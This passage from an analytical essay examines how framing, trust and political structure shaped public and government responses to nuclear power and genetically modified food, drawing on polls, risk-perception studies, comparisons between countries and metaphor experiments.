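| Government "promoting the increased use of nuclear power" | 39% | 53% |
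| Building more plants to help "solve America's energy problems" | 44% | 48% |
| Using nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity" | 54% | 43% |

Some of this 20-point range may be a framing effect, because two of the questions gave people a reason to say yes. The questions also describe different policies, so someone who wants to keep the existing reactors but build no more could answer yes to the last question and no to the first. Voters in Maine took the first part of that position in 1980 and 1982, when they refused to close the state's only reactor.

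Wording doesn't explain every gap between polls. Bisconti Research, a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, asks almost exactly the same question as Gallup. It found about three-quarters support in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, while Gallup found 55 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025. Differences in sampling or in the preceding questions could explain the gap. Because results vary this much between pollsters, a politician who wants to claim public backing can usually find a poll to cite, and the trend within one series is more informative than any single percentage.

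Polls also tend to hide indifference. When pollsters in 1979 let people say they were undecided, about one in three did.

### Why reactors frighten people more than cars

In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied what people mean when they call something risky. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, students, business people and risk experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20. They also rated every item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills many people at once, and whether they can think about it calmly or feel dread.

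The experts' scores followed the number of people each activity killed per year more closely than the other groups' scores, which followed it only moderately. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, although it had killed very few Americans. The business people ranked it eighth.

Part of the reason was how many deaths they expected in a bad year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. *Rating the Risks*, the group's account of these results, contrasts this with a government estimate of 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. That comparison makes the experts look better than it should, because the government figure left out later deaths from cancer. Physicists who reviewed a draft of the government study had criticised its treatment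 of those deaths.

The nine characteristics fell into two groups. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and hard to control. "Unknown risk" covers those that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on both. X-rays also involve radiation, but people rated them as familiar and much less dreadful, so radiation alone cannot explain the fear of nuclear power.

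Slovic's work provides much stronger evidence for dread as a predictor of perceived risk than for unfamiliarity, although it is often summarised as showing that both predict it better than expected deaths do. The League members' and students' scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Unfamiliarity was not among those predictors. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the original study with 83 Americans recruited online and found that dread had become even more important. Their participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50.

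Perceived benefits had changed more. People in the 1978 study thought nuclear power had very few benefits, whereas those in the repeat study gave it a benefit score of 58, above the average of 42 for all 30 items. Both samples were small, and the first was far from typical of the country. The method also compares average ratings across hazards, so it explains why people fear reactors more than bicycles, but not why some people oppose reactors and others don't.

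If dread comes from features such as catastrophic potential and lack of control, a new slogan is unlikely to remove it. This helps explain why the "runaway" package suited nuclear power so well, since it expressed a fear many people already had.

### Nuclear power as a remedy for climate change

Supporters of nuclear power began to cite climate change, and early American polls suggested that the argument worked. When pollsters asked whether people would support more nuclear power as a way to prevent global warming, 39 percent said yes in 1997, 52 percent in 2001 and 61 percent in 2006. However, the question included the claim that nuclear power would reduce warming, which many people did not believe. In polls cited by HuffPost, 44 percent thought that nuclear plants contributed at least something to warming.

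Two British studies published in 2008 examined what such a "yes" means. *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate*, by Karen Bickerstaff and colleagues, combined a national survey with focus groups, which are small discussions led by a researcher. Many participants disliked nuclear power at first, mainly because of its waste. Some softened their position when the discussion turned to nuclear power as a response to climate change. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance". These people still thought reactors were dangerous, but would tolerate them if the alternative was worse.

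Nick Pidgeon, Irene Lorenzoni and Wouter Poortinga surveyed 1,491 people in Britain in 2005 for *Climate change or nuclear power—No thanks!* Slightly more than half would accept new nuclear power stations if they helped to tackle climate change. But more than three-quarters thought renewable energy was a better way to do it, and few preferred nuclear power when they could choose. A government could therefore report majority support for reactors if the only alternative it offered was a hotter planet, but would find that most people wanted something else if it added wind and solar power to the list.

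American polls of 2025 and 2026 partly fit this pattern. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 59 percent favoured more nuclear plants, up from 43 percent in 2020, but 68 percent favoured more wind power and 77 percent more solar. When Pew asked people to give the main reason for their view in their own words, 40 percent of supporters said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, and 44 percent of opponents named safety.

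Concern about climate change cannot explain the whole increase, though. Republicans' support for more nuclear plants rose by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, about as much as Democrats'. Over roughly the same period, the share of Republicans who wanted the country to put fossil fuels ahead of wind and solar doubled to 71 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). People who want more oil and coal are unlikely to want reactors mainly to cut emissions. Nuclear power now seems to attract some people as clean energy and others as reliable domestic energy, which may be why the gap between the parties is smaller for nuclear power than for other sources.

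### Support for modified medicine and opposition to modified food

The European Commission's opinion survey, Eurobarometer, has covered biotechnology since 1991. Questions about specific applications, added in 1996, showed that most Europeans strongly supported genetic engineering in medicine but were far more doubtful about its use in food.

The difference between attitudes to medical uses and to modified food persisted in the 2010 survey. Sixty-four percent approved of gene therapy, many of them only if strict laws governed it, and 63 percent approved of research on embryonic stem cells. Opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. If this opposition came from a general fear of tampering with genes, gene therapy would have met at least as much of it, since it alters human beings.

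George Gaskell and colleagues examined how answers were related in the 1996 survey, which asked whether each application was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. People often supported applications they considered risky if they also thought them useful and morally acceptable. Moral objections worked almost as a veto, however useful people thought an application was. Shoppers could see little benefit in the first modified crops, which mainly saved farmers time and money. Regulators concentrated on proving that these crops were safe, although perceived risk affected support less than usefulness or moral acceptability did in these results.

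### What people asked in the focus groups

Between 1998 and 2000, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for their report *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. They also interviewed officials, scientists, company staff and campaigners about what they thought the public believed. Many of the officials and scientists thought people opposed genetically modified food because they did not understand it, wanted zero risk, or had been misled by the press.

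The focus groups gave little support to any of these views. Participants in all five countries asked similar questions:

- Why do we need these crops, and who benefits from them?
- Who decided to develop them, and why did nobody tell us before they were in our food?
- Has anyone seriously studied the long-term effects?
- Can regulators control large companies?
- Who will be responsible if something goes wrong?

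Few participants knew much about genetics, and some made factual mistakes. But a course in genetics would not have answered their questions, which were about motives, power and liability. Participants drew on their own experience instead. They knew that pollen travels, that people break rules, and that experts had missed dangers before. They did not expect zero risk, but officials angered them by denying uncertainties that seemed obvious.

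The focus groups are strong evidence that ignorance alone does not explain opposition. But a few hundred people cannot represent five countries, and discussion may encourage participants to give reasons that sound more considered than their everyday reactions.

Researchers who still think knowledge matters also have evidence. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, only 41 percent of people correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes don't contain genes but modified ones do. People who believe that statement misunderstand what the dispute is about. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the United States, France and Germany, and found that the strongest opponents of modified food scored lowest on a science test but rated their own understanding highest. In an American study published the same year, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students how scientists modify crops,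 and the students became more favourable towards them. For nuclear power, the National Academies reports that people with less technical expertise are more likely to oppose it.

Yet the link between knowledge and attitudes is usually weak. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined almost 200 surveys from 40 countries and found only a slight tendency for people who knew more science to view it more favourably. The relationship was even weaker for genetically modified food. Better teaching would probably correct some mistaken fears and win over some people, but it would not answer the questions about benefit and responsibility.

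### Mad cow disease and the cost of reassurance

There is little evidence for the common claim that experts caused the backlash by promising too much, which is separate from the claim that they played down the dangers. Three years after the "too cheap to meter" speech, only 20 percent of Americans in a 1957 poll thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits. Another 56 percent thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely. Most of the public had never accepted the promises, so disappointment is unlikely to explain much of the later opposition.

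False reassurance did more damage, most clearly in the British case of BSE, or "mad cow disease". Vets identified the disease in cattle in 1986. Three years later a government working party judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance and mostly left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new and fatal brain disease, probably caused by BSE. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

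A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk was remote, and they kept reassuring the public because they were afraid of causing panic. The inquiry called this reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the danger turned out to be real.

It is harder to show that BSE caused the opposition to modified food. In the autumn of 1996, more than six months after the announcement, Eurobarometer found that about two-thirds of people in Britain who took a side still supported modified food. By 1999 fewer than half did. The fall came after unlabelled soya had arrived in the shops and newspapers had taken up the issue. Marris and colleagues also found that participants treated BSE as a typical example of how governments behave, rather than as the event that had destroyed their trust. BSE probably made people less willing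 to believe the next official assurance, but only once a new dispute arose.

The BSE scandal changed British institutions. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers, much as the AEC had both promoted and regulated reactors. In 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which inspects slaughterhouses and can have unsafe food withdrawn from sale. The reform was both lasting and relevant to safety, since the agency has remained in place through several changes of government and after most public interest in BSE faded.

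American nuclear officials made similar mistakes. In the mid-1960s the AEC updated its study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could kill 45,000 people. It sent Congress a short letter instead of publishing the result. When the study later became known, it damaged the credibility of the AEC and its successor. Support for nuclear power continued to decline despite the industry's advertising. In 1983 the industry's new publicity committee planned to spend about $27 million, while critics were spending roughly $4 million a year.

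### Distrust of institutions and dislike of the technology

A better regulator may win over people who distrust the current one, but probably not people who dislike the technology itself. Polls after the Three Mile Island accident offer a rare chance to distinguish these reactions. A week after the accident, 67 percent of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, up from 64 percent the previous October. But consistent majorities believed that the plant's owner had hidden the danger, and most people thought that government officials had understated it. The accident seems to have hurt the reputation of the people in charge more than that of reactors.

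Other answers from 1979 suggest that stricter rules could have won over most doubters. Only 15 to 20 percent of Americans wanted to close every reactor for good. Between 67 and 75 percent supported a pause in building until safety questions had been answered, but only 21 to 26 percent would have opposed new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. These doubters wanted a regulator they could rely on, which fits the "public accountability" package much better than "runaway".

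For modified food, distrust may be partly a result of dislike. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three sets of British survey data to test whether trust in regulators determined people's views of modified food or those views determined trust. The second explanation fitted the data better. People seemed to start with a general feeling about modified food, and those who disliked it then doubted the officials who approved it. Surveys taken at one moment can't prove which caused which, but the result suggests that a more trustworthy regulator may not make an unwanted product popular. Stronger oversight is likely to win over people who object to how a technology is controlled, but less likely to persuade those who, like many in the European focus groups, see no reason to have the product at all.

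## What comparisons between countries show

Governments facing similar shifts in public opinion have made very different decisions about the same technology. French public support for nuclear power fell from roughly three-quarters in 1974 to less than half in 1978, but the state kept building reactors. American utilities cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989, while France cancelled two (Delmas and Heiman, 2001, *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*).

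Reactors work in much the same way in both countries, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference. If two cases have different outcomes but are alike in every respect except one, that exception is probably the cause.

Real countries are never so alike. France and the United States also differ in their courts, party systems, coal reserves and ownership of electricity companies. Even three possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and two countries can show at most two of them. Countries also copy each other. In a chapter of Bauer's book, the sociologist Dieter Rucht points out that stricter reactor standards won by protesters in one country could spread to countries with hardly any protest. The evidence is stronger when researchers can also follow one country over time or compare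 how it treated two technologies.

### The United States and South Korea

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared the sociotechnical imaginaries behind nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. When planning the research, Jasanoff and colleagues explained that they included an Asian country partly because earlier comparisons had mostly covered Western countries.

Americans imagined nuclear power as a technology that might run out of control, and the state as the responsible regulator that would contain it. Officials tried to contain public fear as well as radiation. After the Three Mile Island accident, local residents wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that environmental law did not require this.

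Jasanoff and Kim call the South Korean imaginary "atoms for development". President Park Chung Hee, who had seized power in 1961, used an article in the 1972 constitution to direct the state to promote science and technology for economic growth. Nuclear technology also appealed as a source of weapons, and an earlier president had asked a physicist in 1957 whether the country could build atomic bombs.

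The two countries responded differently to the same accidents. After Three Mile Island, the NRC paused new operating licences. South Korean newspapers also questioned the safety of the country's reactors, but the government treated safety mainly as a technical problem for its engineers and kept building. South Korea also had a much lower limit on liability. In 1975 an operator there would have had to pay at most about $6 million after an accident, when the American limit was $560 million.

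The hope of national development seems to have influenced even some opponents of nuclear power. In the 1990s an international consortium planned to supply North Korea with South Korean-designed reactors. Many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power at home welcomed the plan because they expected it to reduce tension and hardship.

However, South Korea was also a dictatorship for most of the period in which it built its first reactors, so protest was dangerous whatever people believed. Reactor safety became a major issue in the National Assembly in 1988, a year after the country began to democratise, and the government invited foreign experts to review two planned reactors. Scott Valentine and Sovacool identified six conditions that helped nuclear power expand in Japan and South Korea. One was clearly a framing, a campaign linking technology to national revival, but most of the others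 were political, such as centralised energy planning, the suppression of challenges to authority and low levels of activism.

Money also mattered. After protests had defeated several proposed sites for nuclear waste, the South Korean government offered the host region $300 million, an annual fee and the headquarters of the nuclear company. The city of Gyeongju voted to accept in 2005. Park and Sovacool argue in *The contested politics of the Asian atom* that such facilities tend to go to remote and poor communities.

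They also describe both countries' commitment to nuclear power as "unwavering" after Fukushima, which is too strong. Japan had no reactors running for almost two years from 2013, and a South Korean president announced a gradual phase-out in 2017, which the next president abandoned. Political structure probably explains better than framing why South Korea kept building reactors. The framing better explains why its officials treated accidents as a reason to improve Korean engineering.

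### Why France kept its promises to the industry

France also linked reactors to national recovery. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht describes how engineers and officials presented nuclear technology as a way to restore French greatness after defeat and occupation in the Second World War. This ambition influenced reactor design. The French atomic energy commission favoured gas-cooled reactors that ran on natural uranium and could make plutonium for weapons. The state electricity company, EDF, wanted its own version to produce affordable power and show the value of a nationalised industry.

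In 1969 France nevertheless dropped the French design for an American one, which it built under licence from Westinghouse. Officials still justified the programme as a route to national independence, though now mainly from imported oil. Because they used the idea of independence to justify both reactors, it cannot explain why France chose one over the other. It can help explain why France wanted a large nuclear programme at all, although a country with little oil or gas had practical reasons to want one.

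Delmas and Heiman focus on whether companies could rely on the state. A reactor takes 4 to 16 years to build, and its owner can't easily sell it or use it for anything else. Anyone paying for one therefore needs a "credible commitment", a promise that the government is unlikely to break during construction.

Delmas and Heiman argue that independent courts and divided powers make a government's promises less credible once determined opponents can use those institutions. Economists often argue that they make promises more credible, because no single politician can break them. In the United States, more than a dozen congressional committees had some authority over nuclear energy by 1977, and state commissions could stop utilities from charging customers for reactors they judged unwise investments. Lawsuits against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982, and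 the NRC responded with more rules, which gave opponents more grounds to sue.

French opponents had few such openings. The president and ministries set policy, and party discipline usually ensured that parliament agreed. Local inquiries collected written comments but held no hearings, and the government never refused a licence. Courts twice suspended construction, but the highest administrative court allowed it to restart within six months.

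Between 1974 and 1984, reactor construction ran an average of about five and a half months late in France and more than three years late in the United States, where the delays added heavily to utilities' interest costs.

The theory fits the delays better than the collapse in American orders. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, before most of the lawsuits that Delmas and Heiman counted. Delmas and Heiman also argue that judges became more hostile to nuclear power, but the Supreme Court sided with the industry or the NRC in four important cases between 1978 and 1983. Opponents could still cause costly delays with cases they lost. Political protection also does not guarantee cheap reactors. EDF began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original cost estimate.

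The French system also protected the industry from justified criticism. Delmas and Heiman suggest that officials might have hidden an accident like Three Mile Island if one had happened in France. Fuel did melt at the Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980, and neither accident received much public attention. France did not make its nuclear safety authority legally independent until 2006. France stayed committed to building reactors for decades, but for much of that time outsiders could do little to check their safety.

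Political structure explains more of the difference between the United States and France than framing does. People in both countries had heard similar promises and warnings, but opponents in the United States had many more ways to delay a reactor.

### Where protest succeeded

Rucht gave each of 16 countries a score for opposition to nuclear power, based on the size of its protests and how disruptive they were. He then compared the scores with how much of the nuclear capacity planned in 1974 was running in 1988. These are some of the results:

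| Country | Protest score | Capacity in 1988 compared with the 1974 plan |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 8 | As planned |
| France | 6 | 150% more |
| Switzerland | 5 | 48% less |
| Austria | 4 | 100% less (none running) |
| United States | 4 | 57% less |
| Japan | 4 | 89% more |
| Italy | 1 | 100% less (none running) |
| Belgium | 0 | 324% more |

Strong protest was neither necessary nor sufficient to stop reactors. Of the eight countries that scored at least 4 for protest strength, five fell short of their plans. Among the eight with weaker protest, Italy and Norway had no reactors running. The scores are Rucht's own estimates. Also, 1988 was too early to see the full effect in West Germany, which had already dropped plans for further expansion.

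French protesters were more often violent than German ones, but they achieved less. Between 1970 and 1992, 24 percent of French protests involved violence, compared with 10 percent of German ones. Lawsuits and protests at official hearings made up almost 10 percent of the German total and 2 percent of the French. German opponents probably used these methods more because the methods were more likely to work in Germany.

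Referendums gave opponents another chance to stop nuclear power. In 1978 just over half of Austrian voters rejected a completed reactor, and it never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed its remaining plants. But a vote may not produce a lasting rule. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but later governments abandoned the deadline and some reactors are still running.

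In a related study of eight European countries, Midttun and Rucht found that energy resources, industry and military interests explained much of the variation in nuclear policy around 1974. By the late 1980s, how easily opponents could influence decisions mattered more. Sweden still did not fit, so they added a third group of causes, including disagreements among leaders and unexpected events. With so many possible causes and only eight countries, they were likely to find an explanation for each country, whether or not it was right.

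### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. The closure is hard to account for with any of the three explanations. Closing existing reactors went against the owners' interests, and other countries with strong protest movements and independent courts kept their reactors. Protesters had been warning of catastrophe since the 1970s, so framing alone can't explain why the decision took so long.

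The historian Radkau traces the mass movement to 1974 and 1975, when thousands of people opposed a reactor at Wyhl and protesters occupied the site. He doubts that the press created the movement. An official inquiry found that only 123 of about 20,000 press articles from 1970 to 1974 mentioned any criticism of nuclear energy. That finding is hard to reconcile with Kepplinger's evidence of hostile coverage in those years.

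West Germany had plenty of coal and no nuclear weapons programme, and until the late 1960s its electricity companies had little enthusiasm for reactors. The federal government left much of the licensing to the states. In 1979 the conservative government of Lower Saxony stopped plans for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Gorleben. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after losing national office in 1982, and the Greens entered parliament in 1983 under a voting system that gives seats to fairly small parties.

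Germany's Social Democrats and Greens formed a government in 1998. Their phase-out law of 2002 banned new reactors and capped how much electricity existing ones could still produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. In 2010 a conservative-led government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. It reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The Greens then won control of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, which conservatives had led since 1953. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government later let the last three run a few months longer because Russia had cut gas supplies.

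Germany's official reactor safety experts reported in May 2011 that the country's plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. That finding could have supported improving the reactors instead of closing them. But an ethics commission appointed by Chancellor Merkel, which included church leaders and a philosopher, recommended leaving nuclear power within about ten years. Merkel told parliament that Fukushima had changed her view of "residual risk", the small chance of disaster that remains after every precaution. Radkau describes residual risk as the most controversial issue in the nuclear dispute of earlier decades. Better equipment can reduce this risk but never remove it, so people who find it unacceptable will want reactors closed.

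Fukushima and the state election explain the timing, and the political system explains how a protest movement came to write national law. But the framing strongly influenced Germany's decision to close its reactors instead of tightening safety rules. After the same accident, the French government chose to strengthen its reactors and keep them running. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, partly for investments they had made after the 2010 extension.

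### Product, process and programme

Sheila Jasanoff's chapter in Bauer's book compares how three countries regulated the release of genetically modified organisms in the 1980s. She gives the label "process" to Britain, although people often apply it to the European Community, whose 1990 directive also regulated organisms by how they were made.

| Country | Label | Main question for officials | Main response to critics |
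|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Product | Is this particular plant, food or pesticide dangerous? | Scientific committees |
| Britain | Process | What could happen when this modified organism is released? | A place for an environmentalist on the expert committee |
| Germany | Programme | How should the state manage the technology's place in society? | A parliamentary inquiry and a special law |

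Two expert reports published in 1989 presented similar evidence differently. The US National Research Council stressed that genetic engineering was precise and that nobody knew of a modified crop that had become a weed. It considered the comparison between modified crops and invasive species weak. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution thought that comparison potentially useful and stressed how much scientists did not know. It also warned that herbicide-resistant crops could lead farmers to spray more damaging chemicals.

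British regulators had often been less cautious than American agencies about chemicals. They wanted evidence of harm to humans, so they allowed chemicals that the Americans banned after tests on animals. Jasanoff suggests that the same preference for direct experience made them review every release of a modified organism, since nobody yet had experience of such releases.

Germany had the widest debate. Environmentalists challenged a factory where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make insulin with modified bacteria, and a court in the state of Hesse stopped the project because no law specifically authorised the technology. Within a year, in 1990, parliament passed a law that did so and created public hearings on proposed releases of modified organisms. The government abolished the hearings in 1993 after the first ones became bitter and unproductive.

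The United States, Britain and Germany all allowed biotechnology to develop, which Jasanoff attributes largely to international competition. In these countries, the framing explains the content of the rules quite well, including what officials reviewed and who sat on their committees, but it explains much less about how strict the rules were. Jasanoff's account ends before the dispute over imported crops, so it can't explain why British and German policy later diverged so far from American policy.

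### What German protesters carried over from nuclear power

Many Germans saw genetic engineering as the next nuclear power. Radkau found that they carried over from the nuclear debate the concept of residual risk and the argument that supporters must prove a technology safe. The parliamentary inquiry of 1984 to 1987 weighed "chances and risks" as earlier hearings on reactors had. It recommended a five-year pause on releasing some modified organisms.

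The comparison between biotechnology and nuclear power was not inevitable. Around 1980, many German environmentalists preferred biotechnology to conventional chemistry because it used less energy. Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, the Social Democrat who chaired the inquiry, had criticised nuclear policy but thought genetics was more like electronics. He argued that politicians could still influence genetics because the debate had begun early.

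Protest against genetic engineering was also harder to organise. The nuclear framing gave critics arguments and an audience, but they had no giant power stations to occupy, and such visible targets had held the anti-nuclear movement together. Few German biologists were willing to criticise the technology in public. Much of the debate concerned embryos and human inheritance, while the chemical industry was mainly interested in making drugs. When parliament passed the genetic engineering law in 1990, the chamber was almost empty. By then most Germans were preoccupied with reunification.

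### Consumers, farmers and retailers

Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, explain the later split between Europe and the United States by how well opponents and supporters of biotechnology could organise. In Europe, public anger strengthened consumer and environmental groups. It also divided producers, because supermarkets and food manufacturers feared losing customers and stopped supporting the biotechnology companies. Most European farmers had not yet planted the crops and had little to lose from a ban. The public was less angry in the United States, and farmers, food companies and biotechnology firms there stayed united.

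The European Union's approval system also helped opponents, because a few governments could delay a crop's approval across the whole EU. In the United States, federal agencies made the main decisions and individual states had less influence. Bernauer (2003) opens *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* by asking whether crop biotechnology will follow nuclear energy, "one of the most unpopular and uneconomical innovations in history".

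This account explains the strictness of European policy better than Jasanoff's labels do. The process-based definition had been in European law since 1990, but approvals stopped only after modified soya reached the shops and retailers turned against it. Simple protectionism is a weaker explanation, because Europe had large biotechnology companies that wanted approvals. But an account based on interests still needs to explain why European consumers were angry. People in the focus groups asked who benefited and who decided, which suggests that framing was part of the reason.

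Skogstad (2011) argues in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* that the European rules reflect a compromise between two framings. Opponents described modified organisms as new and risky, and linked this to demands for openness and public participation. Supporters replied that scientists could identify the risks, and world trade rules strengthened their case. The EU combined scientific risk assessment with labelling and public consultation. Keeping out foreign crops would not by itself have required all of these measures.

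### One country, two technologies

France built reactors with little regard for protest, but in 1999 it was one of the five governments that blocked new genetically modified crops. In the United States, lawsuits and hearings delayed reactors for years, while modified crops reached the market with relatively little difficulty. Political structure can't explain by itself why each country treated the two technologies so differently, because the presidency, legislature and courts were much the same in both disputes. National culture can't either, because a general French faith in technology, or a general American distrust of it, would have led each country to treat reactors and crops similarly.

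Part of the difference came from whether people could refuse the product. French households bought electricity from a state company with a near-monopoly, so someone who disliked reactors could not choose another supplier. Shoppers could choose not to buy modified food, and supermarkets could change suppliers within months. American shoppers had less chance to refuse it, because federal law did not require labels and many did not know they were eating it.

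## Experiments on metaphors and framing in general

An experiment can isolate the effect of a description, whereas a comparison of countries cannot, because countries differ in so many other ways. Researchers write two versions of a text that differ only in framing and randomly assign each participant to read one. Random assignment spreads age, politics, earlier opinions and unmeasured characteristics roughly evenly between the two groups. Everyone then answers the same question, and the researchers compare the groups' average answers.

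The gap between the two groups' averages reflects the framing effect plus chance. If 230 people read each version and about two-thirds of them favour a policy, the groups' shares would differ by roughly 9 points or more about one time in twenty even if the texts were identical. A much larger gap is hard to attribute to chance. Groups four times as large would halve the 9-point margin.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

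In the best-known experiment on metaphor and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report about crime in Addison, an invented American city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, while the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both versions contained the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years.

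The students wrote down what Addison should do. Coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police or jails) and reform (such as better schools or less poverty). In the beast group, 74 percent of students proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent in the virus group. Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that influenced them most, while most cited the statistics.

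Further experiments, with participants recruited online, tested how the metaphor worked. Changing a single word, so that either "a beast" or "a virus" was ravaging the city, still produced a gap of 71 to 54 percent. But the word had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for it and then read a report without the metaphor. In another version, participants chose what to investigate before giving advice. Forty percent of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. That gap disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor guides how people interpret what they read next.

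The experiment had no neutral version, so it could not show which metaphor had changed people's answers. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the one-word version, such as "regain its strength", reinforced the metaphor, so they wrote versions without those phrases. Participants ranked five policies taken from *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 follow-up.

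Steen and colleagues ran the experiment once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States and found no effect of the metaphor. The last experiment had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting a small effect. Among those who read "beast", 53 percent put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55 percent for "virus" and 56 percent for "problem". In the two experiments where participants also gave their opinions beforehand, they moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. The news of rising crime may have mattered more than the metaphor, although the question before the text was about large cities in general and the one after it was about a single city with a crime wave.

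Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, concentrating on one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because people in an earlier survey had rated it that way. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the survey in 2014, people rated it closer to reform. The two researchers then counted it as reform, both in a reanalysis of Steen's largest experiment and in a new experiment. Across the two experiments, 34 percent of the beast group and 30 percent of the virus group chose enforcement.

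A sceptic could object that they had changed the counting rule after seeing the results. But they also ran an experiment without the disputed option, in which people chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61 percent of the beast group and 53 percent of the virus group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. With 521 participants, the margin of error is about as large as the difference itself, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly as large as in 2011.

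A German replication is similarly inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people, mostly students, and reported that the effect had appeared again. But it was significant only on a lenient statistical test that looks for an effect in one direction, and only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, although the original study had counted such answers.

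The metaphor probably changes some people's answers, but by less than half as much as the first experiment suggested. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor affected answers more than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In their 2015 data, the metaphor shifted answers by 5 to 7 points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other people to choose enforcement.

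### How large is a typical effect?

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis that combines 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, to estimate an average effect. Each experiment compared a metaphorical text with a non-metaphorical one, so the analysis includes Steen's four experiments but not the 2011 crime study.

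Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert each result into a common unit. They divide the gap between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Brugman and colleagues found an average of 0.11.

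For example, if people who read a plain description of a new reactor rate their support at 50 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, a metaphor with a d of 0.11 would raise that average by 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 points, to 52.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the metaphor would raise the share of supporters from 50 to 54.4 percent, because the 50-point mark would then lie 0.11 standard deviations below the average.

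The table applies the same calculation to other effect sizes.

| Type of effect | d | Support rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 51.6% |
| All political metaphors | 0.11 | 54.4% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 58.7% |
| "Medium" by convention | 0.50 | 69.1% |

The change is smaller when opinion is lopsided. With a d of 0.11, support that started at 20 percent would rise to about 23 percent. A four-point shift would have reversed the result of Austria's 1978 referendum on its completed reactor. But the effect is small compared with the 20-point range that American pollsters got in 2005 by asking about nuclear power in different ways.

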